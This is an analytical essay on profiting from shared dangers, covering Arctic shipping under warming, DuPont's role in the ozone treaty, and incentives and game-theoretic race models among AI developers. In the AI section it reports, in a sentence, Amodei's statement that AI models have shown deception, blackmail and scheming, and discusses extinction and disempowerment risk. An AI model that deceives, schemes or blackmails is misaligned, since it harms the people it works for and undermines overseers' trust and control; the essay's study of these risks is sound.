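Outside the laboratory, some states earn money from a danger that threatens everyone. Warming melts the sea ice along Russia's northern coast, which makes it easier to ship goods and drill for oil and gas there. But averting a danger can also be profitable. In 1986 the American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them, partly because it expected to earn more from the replacements.

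### What the melting ice is worth

The Northern Sea Route runs for about 5,600 kilometres along Russia's Arctic coast. It saves seven to ten days on a voyage to Asia compared with the Suez Canal, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Ships carried only 3.7 million tonnes along the route in 2014 (Humpert, *Russia Sets New Arctic Shipping Record*). *Russia's Northern Sea Route Breaks 40 Million-Tonne Barrier For First Time* (Humpert, 2026) shows that traffic reached about 35 million tonnes by 2021 but then nearly stopped growing. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 was a record 41.4 million tonnes, about half of what President Vladimir Putin had ordered for 2024. Officials once talked of 270 million tonnes by 2035, but the current plan is for 110 to 150.6 million, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026).

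Little of this cargo uses the route as a short cut between Europe and Asia. *Through Cargo Nearly Doubles on Russia's Arctic Route* (Teige, 2026) reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear company that runs the route, counts nearly 6.3 million tonnes of through traffic in the 2026 season. That is twice the 2025 figure but only about 15% of the total, and independent trackers expected rather less. Most of the rest is Russian oil and gas on its way to customers, or supplies for Arctic towns and building sites. Clingendael's *Cold Ambitions* (2026) explains that an Arctic gas project has no other practical way to ship its product, while a container line can choose Suez. In 2026 the first scheduled container service between China and Europe had about nine weeks of open water, and its capacity for the whole season was smaller than that of one of the largest container ships (Yakut, 2026, *The Arctic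 Express as sailed*). So gas fields have probably contributed at least as much as warming to the growth in traffic.

The Arctic's oil and gas are a larger prize. *Circum-Arctic Resource Appraisal* (Bird, Charpentier and colleagues, 2008), a US Geological Survey study, estimates that the region holds 90 billion barrels of undiscovered oil and 1,669 trillion cubic feet of undiscovered gas. Oil & Gas Journal gives these as 13% and 30% of the world's undiscovered totals. About 84% of the Arctic's undiscovered oil and gas lies offshore, where ice most hinders extraction, and most of the gas is in Russian territory. At $70 a barrel the oil would sell for about $6 trillion, though the estimate covers whatever companies could technically extract, and extraction in the far north is very expensive. Burning all the oil would release about as much carbon dioxide as the world's fossil fuels now do in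 a year. Gautier (2011), in *U.S. Geological Survey circum-arctic resource appraisal*, judges that the oil matters greatly to Arctic countries but is probably too little to change where the world gets its supply.

Some politicians have openly welcomed the benefits of a warmer climate. In 2003 Putin told a climate conference in Moscow, half joking, that two or three degrees of warming might suit a northern country, since Russians would spend less on fur coats and harvest more grain. His government has since built nuclear icebreakers and backed large gas and oil projects on the Arctic coast. In 2019 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that shrinking sea ice was creating new opportunities for trade, and the United States then refused to sign a joint declaration of Arctic states that mentioned climate change. Greenland, by contrast, stopped issuing licences for oil exploration in 2021, partly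 for the sake of the climate, though companies had searched there for decades without finding oil worth extracting.

Such statements are a poor guide to what governments expect, because it is awkward to talk about winners. In *The Worst of Times*, Magraw (2011) recalls helping to organise a 1990 conference on winners and losers from climate change, and says parts of the American government were unhappy about the subject.

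### Do expected winners cut their emissions less?

Climate policy does not consistently follow expected gains from warming, which would lead cold countries to resist emissions cuts and hot countries to demand them. Sweden, which benefits from warming in some of the same projections as Russia, has taxed carbon since 1991 and has one of the highest rates in the world. Norway began taxing carbon the same year but has continued to export large amounts of oil and gas. At the United Nations climate conference of December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. All four were major oil producers, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were already among the hottest countries on Earth.

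Income from fossil fuels explains this list better than cold weather does. Russia is a bad test case because it is both cold and dependent on selling fuel. Its best-known act of climate cooperation was ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, which could not have come into force in 2005 without Russia. But ratifying required almost no sacrifice, because Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, far above what it was emitting after Soviet industry collapsed. Russia also hoped to sell the spare allowance.

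It is plausible that countries expected to gain from warming hold back on climate action because they want a warmer climate, but a handful of cases can't prove it. A proper test would compare countries with similar wealth and fuel exports but different prospects under warming.

An oil exporter with nothing to gain from warming and a state that wants open water both have reason to oppose a ban on fossil fuels, so their votes at a conference look the same. But only the second would profit from warming itself; the exporter profits from the activity that causes it. If somebody invented a cheap machine for taking carbon dioxide out of the air, the exporter would welcome it because its customers could go on burning oil, while the state that wanted open water would object.

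### Are the gains real?

The belief that cold countries will profit has had respectable support. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, compared each of 166 countries with itself in warmer and cooler years between 1960 and 2010. In simplified form, they estimated

growth = a + β₁T + β₂T²

where T is the country's average temperature that year and a stands for everything else that affects growth. Because β₂ is negative, growth rises with temperature up to a peak at T = −β₁/(2β₂) and then falls. The peak came out at 13°C. A country colder than that grows faster in a warm year, and a hotter one grows more slowly.

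Burke and colleagues then applied this curve to a scenario of very high emissions. By 2100, 77% of countries were poorer per person than they would have been without climate change, and world output was 23% lower. The poorest 40% of countries lost three-quarters of their average income, while the richest fifth gained slightly, mainly because they are cooler. That gain is uncertain, because colder countries also lost when the analysis allowed for delayed effects of temperature.

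The method also exaggerates differences because it lets a small change in growth compound for decades. If warming adds one percentage point to a country's annual growth for a century, its income ends up 170% higher than it would otherwise have been. If warming subtracts one point, income ends up 63% lower. Because losses can't exceed 100% but gains have no limit, the winners' gains can outweigh everyone else's losses in a long enough projection, and warming then appears to enrich the world. Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues argue that this extreme spread comes from ignoring standard growth theory and shrinks once the estimates account for it.

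A more basic objection is that Burke and colleagues, to isolate the effect of local temperature, removed any shock that hit all countries in the same year. If a globally hot year harms every country, their estimate leaves out that harm. To include it, *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) adds average world temperature and rainfall to three existing models, those of Burke and colleagues, Kahn and colleagues, and Kotz and colleagues. The table shows the range across countries of the projected change in income per person in 2100 under very high emissions compared with low ones.

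| Original model | Local weather only | Global weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Burke | −82% to +139% | −97% to −43% |
| Kotz | −21% to +3% | −56% to −11% |
| Kahn | −7% to −2% | −20% to −17% |

Russia, Sweden and Greenland are among the countries that gain when only local weather is included, but every country loses in all three models once global weather is added. *Nature* retracted the 2024 paper behind the Kotz model in December 2025 because of problems with its data, but Neal and colleagues used other data, and every country still loses in the other two models. The finding that every country loses is much more believable than the size of the losses. With global weather included, the Burke model implies that world income would be 86% lower, and the scenario involves far more warming than current policies are likely to produce.

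Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C in global temperature reduces world output by more than 20%, compared with 1 to 3% in studies of local temperature. Cold, rich countries seem to suffer less than hot, poor ones, though the comparison is noisy. Neal and colleagues suspect that trade explains the gap between the global and local estimates, since a country with a failed harvest can normally import food, but not if harvests fail everywhere at once. Bilal and Känzig find that trade can't account for the gap, and they attribute about half of the damage to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature more closely than local temperature.

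This approach has a small sample because the world has only one average temperature each year. Sixty years of data give 60 observations, so a few hot years that happened to coincide with recessions could distort the result. Bilal and Känzig reduce this risk by controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and they get similar estimates from records going back to 1860. They still have to assume that people would respond to lasting warmth much as they respond to a temporary warm spell. *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, based on departures from each country's usual climate, and also finds that no group of countries is immune, including the cold ones.

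A net gain for Russia therefore now looks doubtful, though nobody knows how large its loss would be. Its government could easily go on believing in the gain, because Rosatom can count every tonne of cargo but nobody can observe growth that never happened. Bilal and Känzig calculate that world income per person would be over 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960, a loss hardly anyone noticed. The gains also go to a few powerful companies, while the losses are spread across the whole population, as with leaded petrol. For both reasons, a state may resist efforts to avert a danger that makes its own country poorer.

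Correcting the mistake would not be enough to make such a state cut its emissions. Bilal and Känzig put the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at more than $1,200, and the average cost of avoiding a tonne at $80. If a fifth of the damage fell on the United States, each tonne avoided would save Americans $240, so cutting emissions would pay even if no other country did the same. On the older estimate of about $149 a tonne, they would save only $30, which is less than the cost. But a country that suffered 2% of the damage would save only $24 even on the new estimate, so it would still prefer to leave the cuts to others. Better information would still help somewhat, because it would turn the country from an opponent of mitigation into a free rider.

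### How the ozone treaty came about

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors, who also developed leaded petrol, created chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s as a safe refrigerator coolant to replace poisonous or flammable gases. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because the reaction doesn't use it up.

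DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, and at first it behaved much as the Ethyl Corporation had. One of its executives told the Senate that the theory was "purely speculative", and the company warned that regulation would threaten 200,000 jobs. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Without waiting for that research, American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. People could easily picture the harm, skin cancer, and giving up spray cans was only a minor inconvenience.

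In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The cause was still in dispute, but the "hole" frightened people in a way that a slow decline had not. American officials worked out what a treaty would be worth to the United States. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures, in 1985 dollars, for a treaty that would halve CFC use.

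| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | none | none | 15.7% | 50% |
| US acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
| Treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The EPA's estimated benefits came mainly from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Any estimate that reaches so far ahead is uncertain, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had no such motive, also concluded that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of 60, the true benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

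The loss that the United States could prevent by acting alone, dL, was far greater than the cost of acting, c, so ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for the country. Sunstein considers this the main reason the treaty succeeded. But acting alone would only have postponed the damage. By 2100, other countries' emissions would still have destroyed nearly half of the ozone, so the United States had a strong reason to get every other country to join.

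France, Italy and Britain led the European resistance to deep cuts in CFCs. Britain earned much foreign currency from exporting them, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. The United States proposed a cut of 95% and the Europeans a freeze. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise that required rich countries to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century.

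Two other provisions dealt with countries that might prefer to stay out. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so a country outside the treaty would lose its main suppliers and customers. Without this rule, factories could have moved abroad, which DuPont feared as much as the environmentalists did. The treaty also let poorer countries increase their CFC use for ten years before making cuts. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the switch away from them. The fund started with a few hundred million dollars, which was tiny compared with the benefits the United States expected for itself. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

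Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly, and by the time Sunstein wrote, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. He puts the worldwide cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and the net benefit at more than $900 billion. The EPA's estimate of the benefit for the United States alone is higher because it comes from a different study with a longer horizon, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

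### Did profit produce the treaty, or the treaty the profit?

DuPont changed its position a year before the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the company's commercial interests did much to shape the treaty. By the mid-1980s CFCs were no longer very profitable. The American ban on CFC sprays had left the industry with excess capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and it would have few competitors because they were hard to make. Customers would hardly notice the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of coolant, paying ten times as much for the coolant would add $18 to the refrigerator's price. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed the substitutes in secret.

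Expiring patents on CFCs do not seem to be why DuPont wanted a ban, although some people claim they were. The timeline in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) places their expiry in the 1940s, four decades too early.

But the profit depended on governments. DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the rest were too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because no customer would buy a more expensive chemical while the cheap one was on sale. It changed its mind when regulation looked likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act and won a settlement that required a decision on American production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* presents this as important leverage, because rules that applied only in the United States would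 have put American companies at a disadvantage. NRDC has an interest in presenting it that way, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

Research on substitutes also increased after the treaty. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, compares CFC substitutes with chemicals that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. In an earlier version of the paper, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group after the treaty, and scientific articles by 500%. Dugoua concludes that the substitutes were not already available and ready to use. This fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account better than it first appears to, since knowing which molecule might work does not mean being able to manufacture it safely and cheaply.

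DuPont did not lead on how much to cut CFC production, either. In 1986 it supported a cap rather than a reduction, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the changeover, while the EPA wanted ten. It did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere.

On this evidence, regulation created most of the profit, and the profit then made stricter regulation much easier. ICI also came to see the commercial opportunity, and by 1990 the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. A year later DuPont was urging the EPA to move faster. Britain's earlier resistance suggests how much producers' commercial interests mattered. The British also had skin cancer to fear, but their government opposed a ban in the mid-1980s, when their main producer still had more to lose from one than DuPont did.

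DuPont did not get everything it hoped for. Congress taxed windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs, electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning, and American law limited some substitutes because they also damaged ozone, though less. Other substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. A company that profits from one replacement also has a reason to resist the next. In 2017 Chemours, which had split from DuPont two years earlier, lobbied the EPA for its new coolants and, according to The Intercept (2018), against greener alternatives.

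### Why profit pulled in opposite directions

Fewer than half a dozen large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the same companies were best placed to sell the replacements. A ban could therefore be profitable for the companies that might have blocked it. Russia has no similar replacement to sell. It can't sell a substitute for ice-free Arctic water, and when its customers replace gas with solar panels and batteries, most of the money goes to manufacturers in China. DuPont, one of the CFC makers, also answered to a government that could order it to stop, while no higher authority can give Russia such an order.

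Replacing CFCs was also cheap. It cost the United States $21 billion, which users could spread over new refrigerators and air conditioners as the old ones wore out. Sunstein notes that some of the most influential studies at the time of Kyoto suggested the United States would lose on balance from cutting greenhouse gases, even if every party complied. The newer damage estimates may reverse that conclusion for large economies, but fuel exporters would still lose their income.

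Penalties against outsiders worked for ozone because almost every important buyer and seller of CFCs was inside the treaty. Penalties are weaker when a large buyer stays out, as China has from the heavy Western sanctions on Russia over its war in Ukraine. Those sanctions delayed several Arctic oil and gas projects, and cargo on the Northern Sea Route dipped in 2025. But China kept trading, and the route set a new record a year later.

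## How far artificial intelligence resembles a comet worth mining

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone, and they keep building it partly because it is so valuable. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023) made the first prominent comparison with the film in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He imagines that astronomers find an asteroid and half of them think it has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and he says that half of AI researchers think the same of AI. He then answers the usual objections, including one he calls "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". Tegmark agrees that superintelligence could be enormously valuable, but only if it is *aligned*, meaning that its goals fit with human flourishing.

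The comparison amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. The profit depends on continuing the risky activity.
3. The profit goes mainly to those who decide, while the loss would fall on everyone.
4. Nobody can bind those who decide.

If all four are true, developers will carry on even when the gamble is a bad one for the world.

### A risk that nobody can calculate

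Astronomers can calculate a comet's path from the laws of motion, but forecasts of the danger from AI are only opinions, and Tegmark's "half" is at the high end of what surveys show. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

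Individual estimates vary far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the fair objection that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey question, but their answers probably reflect the polls they were trained on.

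A lack of data doesn't make the risk small, though. Someone who is 90% sure that LeCun is right, and gives a 10% chance that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% is right, would still put the risk at about 2% on average. To dismiss the risk, a sceptic has to be almost certain that the worried experts are wrong.

Another objection is that the warnings are good for business. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that they generate press and impress investors. Tegmark suspects the opposite bias, and quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Both could be true of different people. The most persuasive warnings come from people who gain nothing by them. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that an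 Anthropic employee had resigned over similar concerns shortly before the September statement. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, which would be unlikely to help their careers.

People can study early versions of AI, an advantage they don't have with a comet. In *Import AI 352* (2023), Clark suggested demonstrating the dangers in existing systems, since it is harder to call an asteroid fake when someone has brought a piece of it into the room. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, but he rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical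 grounds alone. Demonstrations of such behavior show that developers don't fully control their models, but not whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 30%.

### Built for its value

In the film, the comet's value is discovered only after the rockets have launched, so we can compare the president's decisions before and after. Companies build AI because it is valuable, and the danger comes with it. No government was about to halt AI before its value was discovered, so the influence of profit is harder to prove. Leaded petrol is a closer parallel, since its makers also created the danger by making a product to sell.

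Tegmark's essay contains the best evidence that AI's profit depends on its danger. It lists things that people once thought developers should never do with a powerful AI: teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, give outsiders' programs access to it, or start an arms race. The first three are now ordinary features that customers pay for. Coding ability also speeds up the development of the next model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, by January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

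But the comet's ore is available only if the comet hits the Earth, while nobody needs an AI catastrophe to make money from AI. A developer would gladly accept a free method of making its models safe, but would probably refuse a free way to halt all AI development, even one that also stopped its rivals. So a developer is more like an oil exporter than a state that wants an ice-free coast.

A comet either hits or misses, whereas developers can make AI safer by degrees, and some safety measures cost them much less than others. Work that stops a coding assistant from deleting customers' files raises income, because it makes the product easier to sell. Stopping models from helping people make biological weapons costs money, and Amodei says that at least some companies have promised to bear a meaningful commercial cost to do it. A long pause could cost a company most of the income it expected from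 its next models. So we should expect the profit motive to discourage companies from delaying development much more than it discourages safety work in general.

Customers also punish some kinds of carelessness. LeCun, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, rejects the idea that a slight mistake with a superintelligent system would let it take over at once, and compares such systems to the first transatlantic jets. Airlines whose planes crash lose passengers, and engineers learn from each crash. These corrections work when failures start small and people can see them, since customers can't leave over a fault nobody has noticed. But Amodei warns that a model's faults may not appear in testing or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

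### What the prize is worth

On 1 April 2024 Linch Zhang (2024) announced a joke start-up, Open Asteroid Impact, which would steer asteroids into the Earth because they are easier to mine on the ground than in space. It described itself as an asteroid mining *safety* company that had to race ahead of more dangerous companies. A year later, in *Behind Open Asteroid Impact*, Zhang explained that the joke was aimed at AI companies that justify racing in this way without showing that they would be safer than their rivals. At one party a venture capitalist took the idea seriously and asked for contact details.

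Matthew Barnett, who had written part of the parody, then argued that the analogy was misleading. Minerals make up less than 1% of world output, so cheap ore from space would do little for human welfare. An AI that could replace researchers and other workers might transform medicine and make people many times richer. Another commenter replied that AI's share of the economy was also small at the time, and that people find new uses for anything cheap enough. They might burn quinoa as fuel, for example, if it cost a thousandth of its present price. Barnett accepted the general point, but answered that minerals are poor substitutes for most other things and can't replace labour.

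Barnett seems right about the minerals. If minerals make up less than 1% of world output, the comet's supposed $140 trillion equals more than a century of mineral sales.

Whether AI's larger prize justifies its risk depends on what the prize includes. In Jones's model with γ at 2, infinite wealth alone would justify a risk of up to 7%, and infinite wealth with a halved death rate would justify up to 30%. The researchers' mean estimate of the risk, which also covers permanent disempowerment, is 16.2%. On these assumptions, AI would not be worth the risk if it only made people rich, but it could be if it also made them live much longer.

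That still compares AI now with no AI ever, while Tegmark was defending a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then the most advanced. About 31 million people die in six months. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a pause that reduced the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would save more lives on average than it lost, since 0.4% of 8 billion people is 32 million. A short pause might reduce the risk by less than that, or might just let a careless rival catch up. But AI's potential benefits are a much stronger argument for building it eventually than for building it as fast as possible.

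### Who gains and who loses

Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over everyone's future.

Yet in Amodei's example most of the value goes to AI's customers. He puts the world's labour at $60 trillion a year and supposes that AI supplies a quarter of it at a fifth of the human cost. Customers would then pay $3 trillion for work that used to cost $15 trillion, and keep the other $12 trillion. The comet's profits, by contrast, would have gone mainly to BASH. But AI's benefits could spread widely without reaching the workers who used to earn the $15 trillion. They would lose that income unless they found other jobs, which is one reason Amodei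 favours progressive taxation.

AI executives could not escape an extinction either, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so greed is too simple an explanation for their behaviour. But the gap between private and public risk is still very large. If a million people own the companies in Amodei's example, they would receive a fifth of the value but suffer only one eight-thousandth of the deaths.

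### Whether anyone can bind the developers

Near the end of his essay, Amodei writes that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest restraints on AI are hard to adopt. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all. Quartz noted that he was speaking "from a podium built out of venture capital", and the warning is odd coming from someone competing for the prize. But he has no obvious commercial reason to say that his industry is too profitable to regulate properly.

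Amodei thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. If one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Tegmark likewise writes, "No player can pause alone." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favours stopping but accepts that this would require all the relevant companies and governments to take part.

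LeCun sees less of a problem. In an exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he says that the worst that can happen is that nobody finds a way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". He is right that AI, unlike a comet, does no harm if people leave it alone. But he assumes that people will hold back, which is in doubt. The need for restraint also makes cooperation more important than it was in the film, because one careful developer can't protect the world from a careless one. Even governments free of capture would have to trust one another to hold back.

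The claim that someone else would build artificial intelligence anyway, which is a form of the replacement excuse, is also convenient. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitability as a story told by the people building the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei warns of the danger but still commits himself to racing.

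Amodei's proposals suggest that governments can do more than his bleakest passage implies. He wants to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips, which he thinks would give democracies a few years in which to build AI more carefully. Within democracies, he thinks law and industry standards could manage the race between companies. He also cites two American laws, SB 53 and RAISE, that require some transparency from AI companies, though neither applies to companies with revenue below $500 million a year. A government can bind the companies on its own territory, as the United States did with the makers of CFCs. But governments also want the benefits of AI. Amodei observes that data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the companies it would have to restrain.

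### Which conclusions survive

The film's simplest lesson, that nobody should try to mine the comet, doesn't apply to AI, which might save enough lives to justify some risk. Developers can reduce that risk without giving up the benefits. They also don't need the danger to persist, whereas Isherwell needs the comet to stay on course.

The comparison gives good reason not to treat a developer's willingness to proceed as evidence that the risk is acceptable, since its owners would receive a far larger share of the gain than of the loss. This holds even if the owners are sincere, would die with everyone else, and sell a product that makes most people better off.

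The comparison also holds whether the risk is 2% or 20%, though the right response would differ. At 2%, cheap safety measures might be enough, and companies have commercial reasons to adopt many of them. At 20%, the world would probably need to delay AI development, and profit makes delay the hardest measure to secure.

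## Whether a greater danger restrains a race to build AI

A company that was certain its next AI system would kill everyone would presumably not build it. Its choice is less obvious if the danger is large but uncertain and it expects its rivals to carry on. Researchers have built formal models of such races since 2013 but disagree about whether a greater danger makes anyone more careful.

### Cutting corners to finish first

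In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

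A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures *enmity*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

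s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. Extra rivals make each team less careful, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. A higher μ makes teams more careful, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams reduce safety to compensate. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

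| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more information usually raise the risk in this model, but there are exceptions. When μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) concludes that information about rivals has two opposing effects. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart in capability, so the danger comes from discovering that they are close.

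A worse disaster makes these teams more careful. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0. Losing to a rival is then half as bad as a disaster, so e is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −100 instead, losing is only a quarter as bad as a disaster, and e falls to 0.25. For five teams that know their own capability, this change cuts the risk of disaster from 44% to 17%.

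But in that model somebody always builds the AI, and each team chooses its precautions only once, so no team can wait or respond to what a rival does. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) look more closely at how industry structure affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Firms again divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety.

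### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable. By September he was calling on companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

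In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm faces any risk while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. *Racing* means advancing at full speed, and *pacing* means keeping level with the threshold by advancing at speed g.

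A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns a profit of

e^(aA₁ − bA₂)

so its profit rises with its own capability at rate a and falls with its rival's at rate b, where a is larger than b. If both firms race, profits grow at a rate of a − b. If both pace, they grow at g(a − b). Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(a − b) in growth. A leader that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)a, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its customers. These two costs are the cutoffs that decide what the firms do, if they start level with each other and with safety:

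- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The hazard here is constant. For a hazard that rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

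Suppose that λ = 0.9, g = 0.5, b = 1 and the firms discount future profits at a rate r = 5. The unit of time is arbitrary. If r = 5 corresponds to a discount rate of 10% a year, the hazard is 1.8% a year. The table compares a smaller and a larger prize, with growth rates converted to the same yearly scale.

| | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit growth if both race | 2% a year | 6% a year |
| Profit growth if both pace | 1% a year | 3% a year |
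| Growth a leader loses by slowing alone | 2% a year | 4% a year |
| Lower and upper cutoffs | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Equilibria when λ = 0.9 | racing and pacing | racing only |

When a is 2, firms that pace together give up one percentage point of growth to avoid a 1.8% annual risk, and each firm's expected profits are 9% higher than if both race. But a leader that slowed alone would give up two points, which isn't worth it, so racing is also an equilibrium. Whether the firms pace depends on what each expects the other to do.

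When a is 4, pacing together means giving up three points of growth to avoid the same 1.8% risk, and each firm's expected profits are 21% higher if both race. The larger prize alone ends restraint, because the danger, the speed of safety research and the harm that each firm does to its rival's profits are all unchanged.

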